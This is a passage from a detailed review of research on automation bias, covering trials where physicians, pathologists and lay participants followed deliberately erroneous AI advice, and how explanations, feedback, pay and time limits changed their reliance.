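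Success with one system in one country also does not guarantee success elsewhere. Pesapane points to computer-aided detection, an earlier generation of software that American clinics adopted widely. Later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the benefit people had assumed.

### Written cases with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. They could read advice from ChatGPT-4o on each case and could also use conventional sources. Half received the model's advice unaltered, while the others received advice in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six cases.

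Three other physicians, who did not know which advice each participant had received, graded the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed. Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%.

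Those averages include three cases in which both groups had the same unaltered advice. If the errors affected the results only in the cases that contained them, a gap of 11.6 points across all six cases means a gap of about 23 points in the other three. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to the medical publication NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

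All the doctors in the trial received advice, as did everyone in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. The trial shows that doctors do worse with partly wrong advice than with unaltered advice, but not whether they would have done better with none.

All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so its results can't establish whether the training helped. After statistical adjustment, the planted errors lowered the trained physicians' scores by 14 points. The course would have halved the loss if untrained physicians would have lost 28 points, but had no effect if they would also have lost 14.

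To test whether training protects doctors from wrong AI advice, researchers would need to give right advice to some trained and some untrained doctors, and wrong advice to the rest. They could then compare how much wrong advice lowered each group's accuracy. Skitka and colleagues made a similar comparison among students trained in different ways, and those taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions. Qazi and colleagues showed that wrong advice could still mislead doctors who had 20 hours of training.

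### The same wrong advice from a person

Wrong advice may mislead people whatever its source. A doctor who gets a confident wrong answer from a respected colleague may well go wrong too. If so, Qazi and colleagues' trial shows that bad advice is harmful, but not that doctors are more easily misled when it comes from a machine.

An experiment that Sánchez describes supports this view. Researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and credited it to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. The physicians were uncertain and relied on the advice whichever source it came from. They do not seem to have trusted the AI more than the expert, or less, as algorithm aversion would predict.

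If doctors followed wrong AI advice because they trusted computers in particular too much, telling them that computers make mistakes might be enough. But if the problem is how people use any advice when they are unsure, doctors need better ways to tell good advice from bad.

The source still matters in practice, because an AI system can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, while a colleague's bad advice reaches only the people who ask for it. A colleague can also sound hesitant, whereas an LLM may write in the same fluent, confident style whether it is right or wrong. Sánchez considers it plausible that this makes automation bias more likely, though the studies he reviewed did not test it.

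### Warnings about unreliable advice

One way to help doctors tell good advice from bad is to label it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked on six written cases. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard set of test questions, plus a score and a traffic light rating the advice on each case. The researchers averaged results from three LLMs of different families to produce these case ratings.

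Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small or substantial. The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because it changes a doctor's estimate of the chance of error in the case at hand, while a benchmark score gives only an average. General knowledge of that kind did little to protect the students in Skitka and colleagues' study.

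The traffic light may work less well outside an experiment. ChatGPT did not make these errors itself, so other models had no particular reason to share them. But models trained on similar text may make some of the same mistakes, and the light would then be green for wrong advice. A doctor who trusts the light is still relying on machines, although trusting three models over one may be sensible.

*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that reports how reliable the AI's reading of a mammogram is. In research presented in December 2026, its use was associated with a sensitivity of 93%. That figure alone is not enough to tell whether radiologists become better at rejecting the AI's wrong readings.

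### Explanations for doctors and for lay people

An AI can also explain its answer so that people can judge its reasoning. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* that tested this on lay people and primary care physicians. They diagnosed skin conditions from images with the help of the AI's diagnosis alone, the diagnosis with a written explanation from an LLM, or example images of similar conditions.

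Explanations made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. An explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the other kinds of help did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% with the diagnosis alone. Explanations also often made them more confident, even in wrong answers.

The physicians were much harder to sway when an explanation did not fit their own judgement. AI advice improved their accuracy overall, by 25.8% with the diagnosis alone and 17.7% with an explanation, although the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Explanations did bring the physicians' confidence more into line with whether they were right, which is useful in a clinic because a doctor who knows she is unsure can ask for a test or a second opinion.

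This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations helped when they made an answer easier to check. A physician who reads that a mole has an irregular border can check the mole. A lay person may not know what counts as irregular or how much it matters, and so has little to judge the explanation by except how convincing it sounds.

Highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the AI's answer can make the answer even easier to check. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation*, six radiologists at one centre read 200 mammograms. When the researchers deliberately made the AI's advice wrong, they recorded automation bias 36.1% of the time. This fell to about 17% when the AI also highlighted the areas behind its answer. Pesapane is wary of such displays because they show where the AI found something but not why, and can make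 a wrong answer more convincing. With only six readers, the study is too small to settle whether highlighting helps.

### Doctors who gained little from a better model

Doctors can also fail to benefit from correct advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked on six complex written cases. Some had only conventional references, while others could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

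Goh and colleagues suggested several reasons why the physicians gained so little, but did not test them. Physicians may have written poor prompts, held on to their own first diagnosis, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. Strictly, only physicians who saw the right answer and rejected it were under-relying on the model, since those who wrote poor prompts may never have seen a good answer.

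The trial in Pakistan is only loosely comparable, because its cases, doctors and models were all different. Its physicians received advice that was already written, so their skill with prompts made no difference, and those with unaltered advice named the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases. This suggests that some of GPT-4's advantage may have been lost before its advice reached the physicians.

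Sánchez suggests that AI has helped more with images than with written cases because its advice on images is easier to check. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at that spot, but a doctor checking a proposed diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning. Doctors who cannot easily tell whether advice is right may follow it when it is wrong and reject it when it is right. This is still a hypothesis, and it does not cover the cancers that Lunit missed, where there was no mark to check.

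### When a doctor should defer

If a model does better alone than the doctors who use it, they might do best simply to accept its answers.

Suppose a physician working alone diagnoses 60 of every 100 cases correctly, an AI diagnoses 80 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Per 100 cases | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 48 | 32 |
| AI wrong | 12 | 8 |

Suppose a physician diagnosing 100 cases would be right in 60 on her own and in 80 if she always deferred to an AI. If their errors are independent, only the AI is right in 32 cases and only the physician in 12. If their errors tend to fall on the same cases, both numbers change, but the difference is still 20. Always deferring would lead her to repeat the AI's 20 errors, but she would have avoided only 12 of them on her own. The other eight would not count as over-reliance, because she would have misdiagnosed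 those cases anyway.

The doctor can be right in more than 80 cases only if she chooses well when to override the AI. If she corrected six of the 12 cases where only she was right, and wrongly overrode the AI in three of the 32 where only it was right, the final diagnosis would be right 83 times. A general feeling that the AI is mistaken is unlikely to pick out the right cases that well. A better reason to override is information the AI never had, such as a symptom the patient mentioned only in person or a drug missing from the record. In the eight cases where both are wrong, choosing between them does not help, but a further test might.

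This supports deferring to an AI by default where it has such a lead, if it performs as well in the clinic. Real patients, unlike those in written cases, can forget their symptoms or give confusing answers, and a specialist might do much better than a generalist. Some diagnostic mistakes also do more harm than others. If the physician suspects a dangerous condition that the AI has ruled out, a safe, inexpensive test is worth ordering even when the AI is probably right.

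There can also be good reason to defer to AI on images. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from the NHS. The system found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but raised slightly more false alarms. When the researchers tried it at 12 sites, the data differed so much from the earlier set that they had to adjust the threshold at which it flagged a case.

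An individual doctor would struggle to notice such a problem. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez recounts that when researchers did so, across 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not work out those rates. To decide whether to defer to the model, they need accuracy figures that a hospital has to collect for them.

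Doctors who defer to AI may also lose some of their own skill. After four Polish centres introduced AI that spots polyps in the bowel, experienced doctors found a precancerous polyp in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4%. The study compared only the three months before the introduction with the three months after, and other changes could explain the fall.

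## Reasoning puzzles solved with an unreliable chatbot

Psychologists can use puzzles that anyone can check with simple arithmetic, whereas a doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis may need another test to check it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave puzzles of this kind to 1,372 people in three experiments. Most could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to be wrong about half the time.

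The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people question the first answer that comes to mind. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, gives the classic example. A bat and a ball together cost £1.10, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The right answer is 5p. Most people think of 10p, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20.

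Shaw and Nave used seven puzzles, reworded because many people have seen the originals. The survey included a chat window with ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Participants could ask it anything or ignore it. If they asked about the current puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation.

### What the chatbot's wrong answers changed

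In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory, a third of them without a chatbot. Those without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones.

These percentages include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. When people consulted it, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

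The 79.8% includes many people who would have made a mistake without the chatbot, because its wrong answer was always the tempting one and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. The chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points overall, but they could only affect the 52.8% of puzzles on which people had asked for them, so accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points. By this rough calculation, out of every 80 people who gave the chatbot's wrong answer, about 27 would otherwise have been right and 53 would have been wrong anyway.

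Right answers had a larger effect, raising accuracy by about 46 points on the puzzles where people asked for them. In an interview published as The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave stresses that people who get a wrong answer do worse than they would have without AI. That is true of the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, but not of the experiment as a whole. With an even mix of right and wrong answers, people with the chatbot would solve about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 45.8% without it. If they behaved the same way with a worse chatbot, one that was right only 36% of the time would leave them doing as well as they would without it.

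Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers by 11.7 points, from 65.3% to 77.0%. Confidence did not fall significantly among those for whom the chatbot was wrong more often. People with the chatbot were overconfident by about 26 points relative to their actual scores, but people without it were also overconfident, by about 20 points.

### A 30-second limit

In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin report in *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test* that time pressure hinders deliberation on this test even without AI. Shaw and Nave found the same on the puzzle without a chatbot.

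| | No limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Solved with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Consulted the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed its right answers | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed its wrong answers | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The 30-second limit made people less accurate. They followed fewer of the chatbot's right answers, whereas greater deference would have led them to follow more. They did not consult it more often or follow more of its wrong answers. Some may have run out of time, since typing a question and reading the reply used up part of the 30 seconds.

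Yet Shaw and Nave also write that time pressure increased "cognitive surrender", their term for accepting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. For this finding, they pooled all three experiments, took every case in which someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, and sorted these cases by what the person did next. The first column below is calculated from the changes they report, and appears to cover people who had neither a time limit nor extra pay.

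| After a wrong answer from the chatbot | Ordinary conditions | 30-second limit | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the chatbot's answer | about 76% | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Rejected it and solved the puzzle | about 18% | 6.2% | 37.1% |
| Rejected it and still got the puzzle wrong | about 6% | 13.8% | about 5% |

In ordinary conditions, people gave the chatbot's wrong answer about 4.2 times as often as they corrected it (76 divided by 18). With the limit, they did so about 12.9 times as often (80.0 divided by 6.2), a ratio about 3.1 times as high. Using a statistical model, Shaw and Nave estimated this odds ratio at 3.19, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 9.88. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect, so the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to about a tenfold increase in the odds.

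Nearly all of the change in the ratio comes from the fall in corrections. If the share of people giving the chatbot's answer had stayed at 76%, the ratio would still have been about 2.9. Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026) accurately describes the result as a 12-point drop in people's tendency to correct the faulty AI. About eight of those 12 points reflect an increase in people who rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong, so most of the drop does not show that people in a hurry defer more.

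Timeouts complicate this further, because Shaw and Nave scored unanswered puzzles as wrong. Suppose a woman doubts the chatbot's answer of 10p, starts doing the sum and runs out of time. With another ten seconds, she would have counted as correcting the chatbot. Instead, she counts as rejecting its answer and failing, or is left out if the analysis excludes unanswered puzzles. Either way, the odds ratio goes up, although she never accepted the chatbot's answer.

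Timeouts could also make deference look lower than it was. People with the time limit followed 72.3% of wrong answers in the second experiment's results but 80.0% in the pooled analysis, so the two analyses must have counted some cases differently. The figures would agree if about one case in ten ended in a timeout and only the pooled analysis left those cases out. Among people who answered in time, the share of wrong answers followed would then have risen from about 75% to 80%.

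The limit clearly reduced the number of errors people caught, but it may have made them only slightly more willing, or no more willing, to accept the chatbot's answers. In the pooled analysis, the odds of solving a puzzle were about 15.5 times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. With the limit, they were 14.3 times as high, so people's accuracy depended on the chatbot about as much as before.

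The time limit also made a correct answer from the chatbot more valuable. Under time pressure, people who consulted it at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles on which it was right and 12.1% of those on which it was wrong, while all participants together solved 32.6% without it. These figures imply that frequent users would do as well with the chatbot as participants did without it if it were right about 35% of the time, compared with about 44% when there was no time limit. The comparison is rough because these people chose to use the chatbot often, but it suggests that even a fairly poor aid can be worth following when time is short.

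### Pay and immediate feedback

The third experiment tested whether people would catch more errors if they were paid for accuracy and given feedback. Some of the 450 online participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among participants who got neither the incentives nor the feedback.

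They also followed more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. Delayed explanations and similar measures had worse results because they also made people reject more right answers.

But pay and feedback also helped people when they worked alone. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 64.2% on the one puzzle without the chatbot, and from 30.7% to 45.5% on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. People who got pay and feedback still did about 19 points worse with a wrong chatbot than without one, compared with about 12 points worse for people who got neither. The extra effort made people more accurate in general, but it did not protect them from the chatbot's errors.

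The same people received both pay and feedback, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, but two later sets of experiments varied pay and feedback separately.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested the effect of pay without feedback. They asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and offered them advice from a language model that was nearly always wrong. In one experiment, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. When the AI was available, these incentives raised the share of right answers from 10% to 17%. They also slightly reduced how often people asked for advice, from an average of 5.44 of the six questions to 4.93.

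Pay alone therefore had a modest effect, though questions about film details are a hard test of it. Trying harder can help someone solve the bat-and-ball puzzle, but not recall a uniform they never noticed.

Feedback seems to matter more. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI chatbot for up to five minutes each. The chatbot always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the helpful chatbot persuaded participants 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%.

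So people can learn to distrust a bad chatbot within a few conversations if somebody tells them when it is wrong, but they could not tell it from a good one by its arguments alone. These questions were harder to check than the bat-and-ball problem. In a preliminary test, students got only 47% of them right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two options.

### Cognitive surrender and deliberate delegation

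Shaw and Nave base their idea of cognitive surrender on a distinction between two kinds of thinking, made famous by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. System 1 is fast and intuitive, and produces the answer 10p. System 2 is slow and takes effort, and can work out that the answer is 5p. Shaw and Nave propose that AI now acts as a System 3, a source of reasoning outside the brain that people can use to support or replace their own thinking.

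They contrast cognitive surrender with "cognitive offloading", in which a person deliberately delegates part of a task and stays in charge of the rest. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave gives the example of a calculator, which does the sum while the person decides what to calculate and what to do with the result. He argues that in cognitive surrender, the AI makes the decision and the person adopts it as their own without noticing.

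The distinction between surrender and offloading is useful, but it depends on what people were thinking, and the experiments mainly recorded their answers. Shaw and Nave counted a case as surrender when somebody consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer, and as offloading when somebody rejected a wrong answer and solved the puzzle. They classed 73.2% of cases as surrender and 19.7% as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's wrong answer but still failed to solve the puzzle.

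A man who thinks hard about the bat and ball, arrives at 10p and then sees that the chatbot agrees would count as having surrendered. A woman who rejects the chatbot's answer and does the sum herself would count as having offloaded her thinking, although she delegated nothing. The count also leaves out every case where the chatbot was right, and people may also have accepted many of those answers without thinking. Manzey and colleagues came closer to observing how people reached their decisions in a simulated space capsule, because they recorded which readings people looked up.

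Shaw and Nave regard surrender as broader than automation bias because they see it as a general dependence on AI for judgement rather than a set of specific errors. Shimabukuro (2026), in a critique written with the help of the chatbot Claude, objects that they assert this difference without demonstrating it, since he finds no prediction in the paper that automation bias does not already make. He has a point, because Mosier and Skitka had already described pilots and students following wrong answers that they could have checked.

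In the pooled analysis, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers rather than correct them, with the odds 4.36 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. People who enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, were less likely to follow them (odds ratio 0.46), as were those who did better on a short intelligence test (0.37). Jones and colleagues also found that people with a high need for cognition were the best at resisting persuasion by a chatbot.

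The result for trust is harder to interpret because participants rated their trust after the puzzles, and most had received no feedback. Someone who had copied the chatbot's answers and believed they were correct would have reason to rate it highly. Trust may therefore have led people to follow the chatbot, or it may have resulted from following it.

### Surrender or reasonable trust

Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is not always irrational, since deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy. But following a wrong answer looks the same whether a person has stopped thinking or has good reason to trust the tool. The researchers deliberately made the chatbot wrong half the time. Participants saw ChatGPT, which many had presumably found reliable on simple sums, and nobody told them this version was different.

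Whether a check is worth making depends on how often someone expects the chatbot to be wrong. Suppose a participant in the third experiment thinks ChatGPT is wrong about one simple puzzle in 20. Leaving the lottery aside, a check that always catches the error gains her 5% of 20 cents, or one cent. If the check takes 20 seconds and her time is worth $10 an hour, it costs her nearly six cents, so she is right not to check. If she knew that the chatbot was wrong half the time, the check would gain her ten cents and be worth making. Participants in the first experiment were not paid for accuracy, so their only reward for checking was the satisfaction of being right. Levy (2022), discussing the test without AI, argues in *What does the CRT measure?* that poor performance on it may come from rational processes.

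The wrong answers also gave people little reason for suspicion. The pilots' false fire warning conflicted with other cockpit instruments, but the chatbot's wrong answer matched the one likely to come to mind first. Someone who thinks of 10p and then reads 10p has two sources that agree, which is normally a good reason to be more confident. This may explain part of the rise in confidence.

In the first experiment, people rejected 20.2% of the chatbot's wrong answers but only 7.3% of its right ones. Some of them must have examined the answers, because otherwise the two rates would have been about the same.

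Shaw and Nave designed the third experiment partly to separate the two explanations. If people follow a chatbot because they think it is accurate, they should follow it less once feedback shows that it makes mistakes. They did, but they still followed 57.7% of its wrong answers, which Shaw and Nave take as evidence that surrender persists. However, participants had only six puzzles with the chatbot. If they consulted it about half the time, as in the earlier experiments, a typical person received only one or two wrong answers, which is very little evidence against a tool a person has used for months. The 57.7% also includes wrong answers given before any feedback had arrived. Reliance fell much further in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where feedback could reveal four wrong answers in a row. It started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, as one would expect of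 people who begin with a good opinion of chatbots and revise it.

Marcoccia and colleagues recognise that following AI advice is usually rational, so they chose questions that their model got wrong. In their first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI, but only 6% when they could consult it. In another experiment, access to the AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100, even though people gave far fewer right answers. The researchers argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain these results, because the AI was unreliable.

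But these participants did not know that the model was nearly always wrong, and whether their trust was reasonable depends on what they could have known. Marcoccia and colleagues gave the same questions to three stronger models, which were frequently right on all but the hardest questions. A participant who expected similar help had good reason to answer rather than say "I don't know". Even when a wrong answer cost ten cents, answering made sense for anyone who thought the advice was more likely right than wrong.

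In a better test, researchers would tell participants at the start that the chatbot is wrong on half the puzzles and pay them enough to make checking worthwhile. If participants still copied its answers without doing the sum, reasonable trust could not explain it. Skitka's students did something fairly similar when they followed most of their aid's wrong instructions despite knowing that it could fail, so it would be a mistake to attribute everything Shaw and Nave found to reasonable trust.

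Reasonable trust can also become misplaced when people carry it over to a different kind of question. In the interview with The Capitol Forum, Shaw describes someone who gets good results from AI in coding, comes to rely on it, and then asks it about mental health without knowing that its accuracy there may be very different. Programmers soon find out when code does not run, but people may never learn that the answers to many other questions were wrong.

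## Diagnostic decisions made under a time limit

A deadline can lead to more wrong decisions because people accept more of an aid's mistakes or because they make more of their own. It is unclear which happened under the 30-second limit in the puzzle study, partly because some people may have run out of time. The difference matters in a clinic, because a doctor whose own judgement gets worse in a rush may be right to rely more on a good aid.

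### Prescribing for imaginary aliens

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had lay people play doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. For one alien, brain fog meant low blood pressure, and low blood pressure with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquillisers. Participants earned a full mark for the best medicine, half a mark for one that worked but matched fewer symptoms, and nothing for a wrong one. They could check any AI recommendation against the rules on the screen, but most people took about a minute per alien.

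An AI recommended the best medicine for 60% of aliens, an inferior one for 20% and a wrong one for 20%. Anyone who always agreed with it would have earned 70% of the marks. One group of participants saw its recommendation, with a short explanation, alongside the puzzle. A second group gave a first answer, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A third group had no AI, and a fourth got a random mix of these arrangements.

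The researchers put two timers on the screen to create time pressure. One showed the time left in the session. The other counted down from a suggested 60 seconds for each alien, turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, and then ran into negative numbers. People who saw the advice after giving a first answer had a suggested 20 more seconds to reconsider. Answers given after the timer for an alien reached zero still counted.

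Swaroop and colleagues define over-reliance as the share of the AI's inferior or wrong recommendations that a participant also chose.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with timers in every other shift. Among those who saw the advice first, over-reliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who gave their own answer first, it was 37% without timers and 42% with them. In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or with none.

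| Second experiment | No AI | Advice first | Advice after a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks earned, no timers | 66% | 77% | 79% |
| Marks earned, timers | 51% | 74% | 76% |
| Seconds per alien, no timers | 86 | 76 | 79 |
| Seconds per alien, timers | 44 | 41 | 55 |
| Over-reliance, no timers | – | 41% | 36% |
| Over-reliance, timers | – | 59% | 44% |

This time, over-reliance rose by 18 points among people who saw the advice first, which is unlikely to be chance. Yet their marks fell by only three points, while the marks of people with no AI fell by 15. The AI gave less than the best advice for 40% of aliens, so the extra over-reliance affected about seven aliens in 100. Even if participants would otherwise have chosen the best medicine for all seven, they would have lost only about five marks, because the AI's inferior medicines still earned half a mark each. The AI's good recommendations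 also helped them avoid many of the mistakes that hurried people made alone.

Some of the 18-point increase may not be deference. A person in a hurry can settle on an inferior medicine even without advice, because it does treat the alien. But time pressure should cause just as many of these mistakes among people who answered before they saw the advice, and their over-reliance rose by only eight points. The timers therefore probably made people defer more when the advice came first. The evidence is weak, though, because with groups of this size a ten-point gap between the two increases could easily be chance.

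### Hurried habits

Swaroop and colleagues ran the second experiment because of a problem with the first. Participants who started with an untimed shift and then did a timed one worked faster when they returned to an untimed shift, and behaved much as they had under time pressure. They seem to have learned a quick way of working and kept it.

Practice would also have made them faster, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, people who saw the advice first and never had a timer took 76 seconds per alien. People given the same kind of advice in the first experiment also worked for 20 minutes in total, but took only 48 seconds per alien in their untimed shifts. They also followed more of the AI's poor recommendations, 51% compared with 41%.

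In *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2010) had 72 students search for targets with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Students who had to hurry in the first session kept following the aid in the second, even when they had time to overrule it. The habit helped them because the aid was so accurate. With a worse aid, hospital staff who were given more time might not start checking more straight away.

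### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Pathologists make these estimates before genetic tests, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. The experts judged each image first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. For half the images, they had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system, very accurate on about half the images and often wrong on the rest.

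Rosbach and colleagues counted a judgement as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, experts switched to the AI's side of 25%. The switch was correct 29 times and wrong 38 times. The 38 wrong switches are the 7% that the study reports, and 19 happened with the time limit and 19 without it.

By this count, the AI did slightly more harm than good, but it made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. It reduced their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second limit. Experts with the AI and ten seconds were therefore more accurate on average than experts with no AI and no time limit. The threshold count misses most of this improvement because an estimate can move closer to the truth without crossing the threshold, as when an expert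 moves from 60% to 50% and the truth is 45%.

In the reversals, the final estimates were wrong by an average of 27.8 points with the time limit and 19.4 without it. Each average comes from only 19 cases with widely varying errors, so the difference could easily be chance.

### How much weight people give to advice

To measure how far the AI pulled the experts' estimates, Rosbach and colleagues started from the weight of advice:

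weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30% tumour cells, the AI's estimate is 10%, and she settles on 20%. The weight is (20 − 30) ÷ (10 − 30) = 0.5, because she has moved halfway to the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely. The formula fails when the first estimate and the advice are the same, and it gives values above 1 when someone moves past the advice and below 0 when someone moves away from it. The researchers therefore used a version that stays between 0 and 1, along with a statistical model of all the estimates.

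With the time limit, the weight of the AI's estimate in the model rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight of the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The adjusted measure rose from 0.48 to 0.54, an increase unlikely to be due to chance.

The example shows how the AI can have more influence on estimates without causing more reversals. The pathologist would end up at 21.8% with a weight of 0.41 and at 20.4% with a weight of 0.48. If the true value is above 25%, these estimates each count as one reversal because both are below 25%. The extra weight adds a reversal only when it moves an estimate across that threshold.

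Rosbach and colleagues think greater reliance on the AI also explains why the errors in these cases were larger. But the extra weight moves the estimate in the example by only 1.4 points, while the average error in the reversals grew by more than eight. For reliance to explain that increase, it would need to have risen far more in those 19 cases than it did in general.

Nor is it clear that giving the AI more weight was a mistake. If two estimates have unrelated errors and neither is systematically too high or too low, the best weight for the advice is

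best weight = variance of own errors ÷ (variance of own errors + variance of the advice's errors)

Variance, a measure of how widely errors spread, grows with the square of their typical size. The time limit raised the experts' unaided error from 13.6 to 15.3 points, or about 13%, which implies that variance rose by about 27%. If 0.41 was the right weight without the limit, the right weight with it was about 0.47, almost exactly the model's estimate. The experts may simply have allowed for their own estimates being worse.

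The two-week gap causes another difficulty, because no group made both estimates without AI. Experts who look at an image again may get closer to the truth without help, and so closer to an accurate AI's estimate. The best evidence of anchoring therefore comes from cases where the AI was further from the truth than the expert's first estimate, and the AI's estimate still had a weight of 0.30 in those cases.

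### Why less time could strengthen an anchor

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described anchoring in 1974, proposed that people start from the first number they see and adjust it until it seems plausible. Adjusting takes effort, so people tend to stop too early. If the first number comes from a diagnostic aid, a deadline could make them stop even closer to it.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course. For each student, participants saw an AI's prediction and facts such as absences and past failures, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to decide. They had practised the task, and the researchers had told them that the AI was 85% accurate. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction.

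Participants rejected 48% of these reversed predictions when they had ten seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time under either time limit. The extra time therefore helped them reject wrong answers they knew enough to recognise, without making them more likely to disagree in general. The size of the benefit is uncertain, as the 95% confidence interval implies that the extra 15 seconds raised rejections by between 1.5 and 27 percentage points.

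Everyone in this experiment worked with the AI in the timed cases. The ten-second limit may have left people anchored on the AI's prediction, or it may just have been too short for them to make sense of the student's record.

### Why experiments on time pressure disagree

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people looking for targets in a simulated drone task relied more on an automated aid when they were short of time. The extra reliance improved their results when the aid was highly reliable, but time pressure made results worse when it was not. The follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), found that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a very reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while people in a hurry followed it and did at least as well as the aid. A deadline can therefore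 correct under-reliance, though this helped less when the targets were easy to see.

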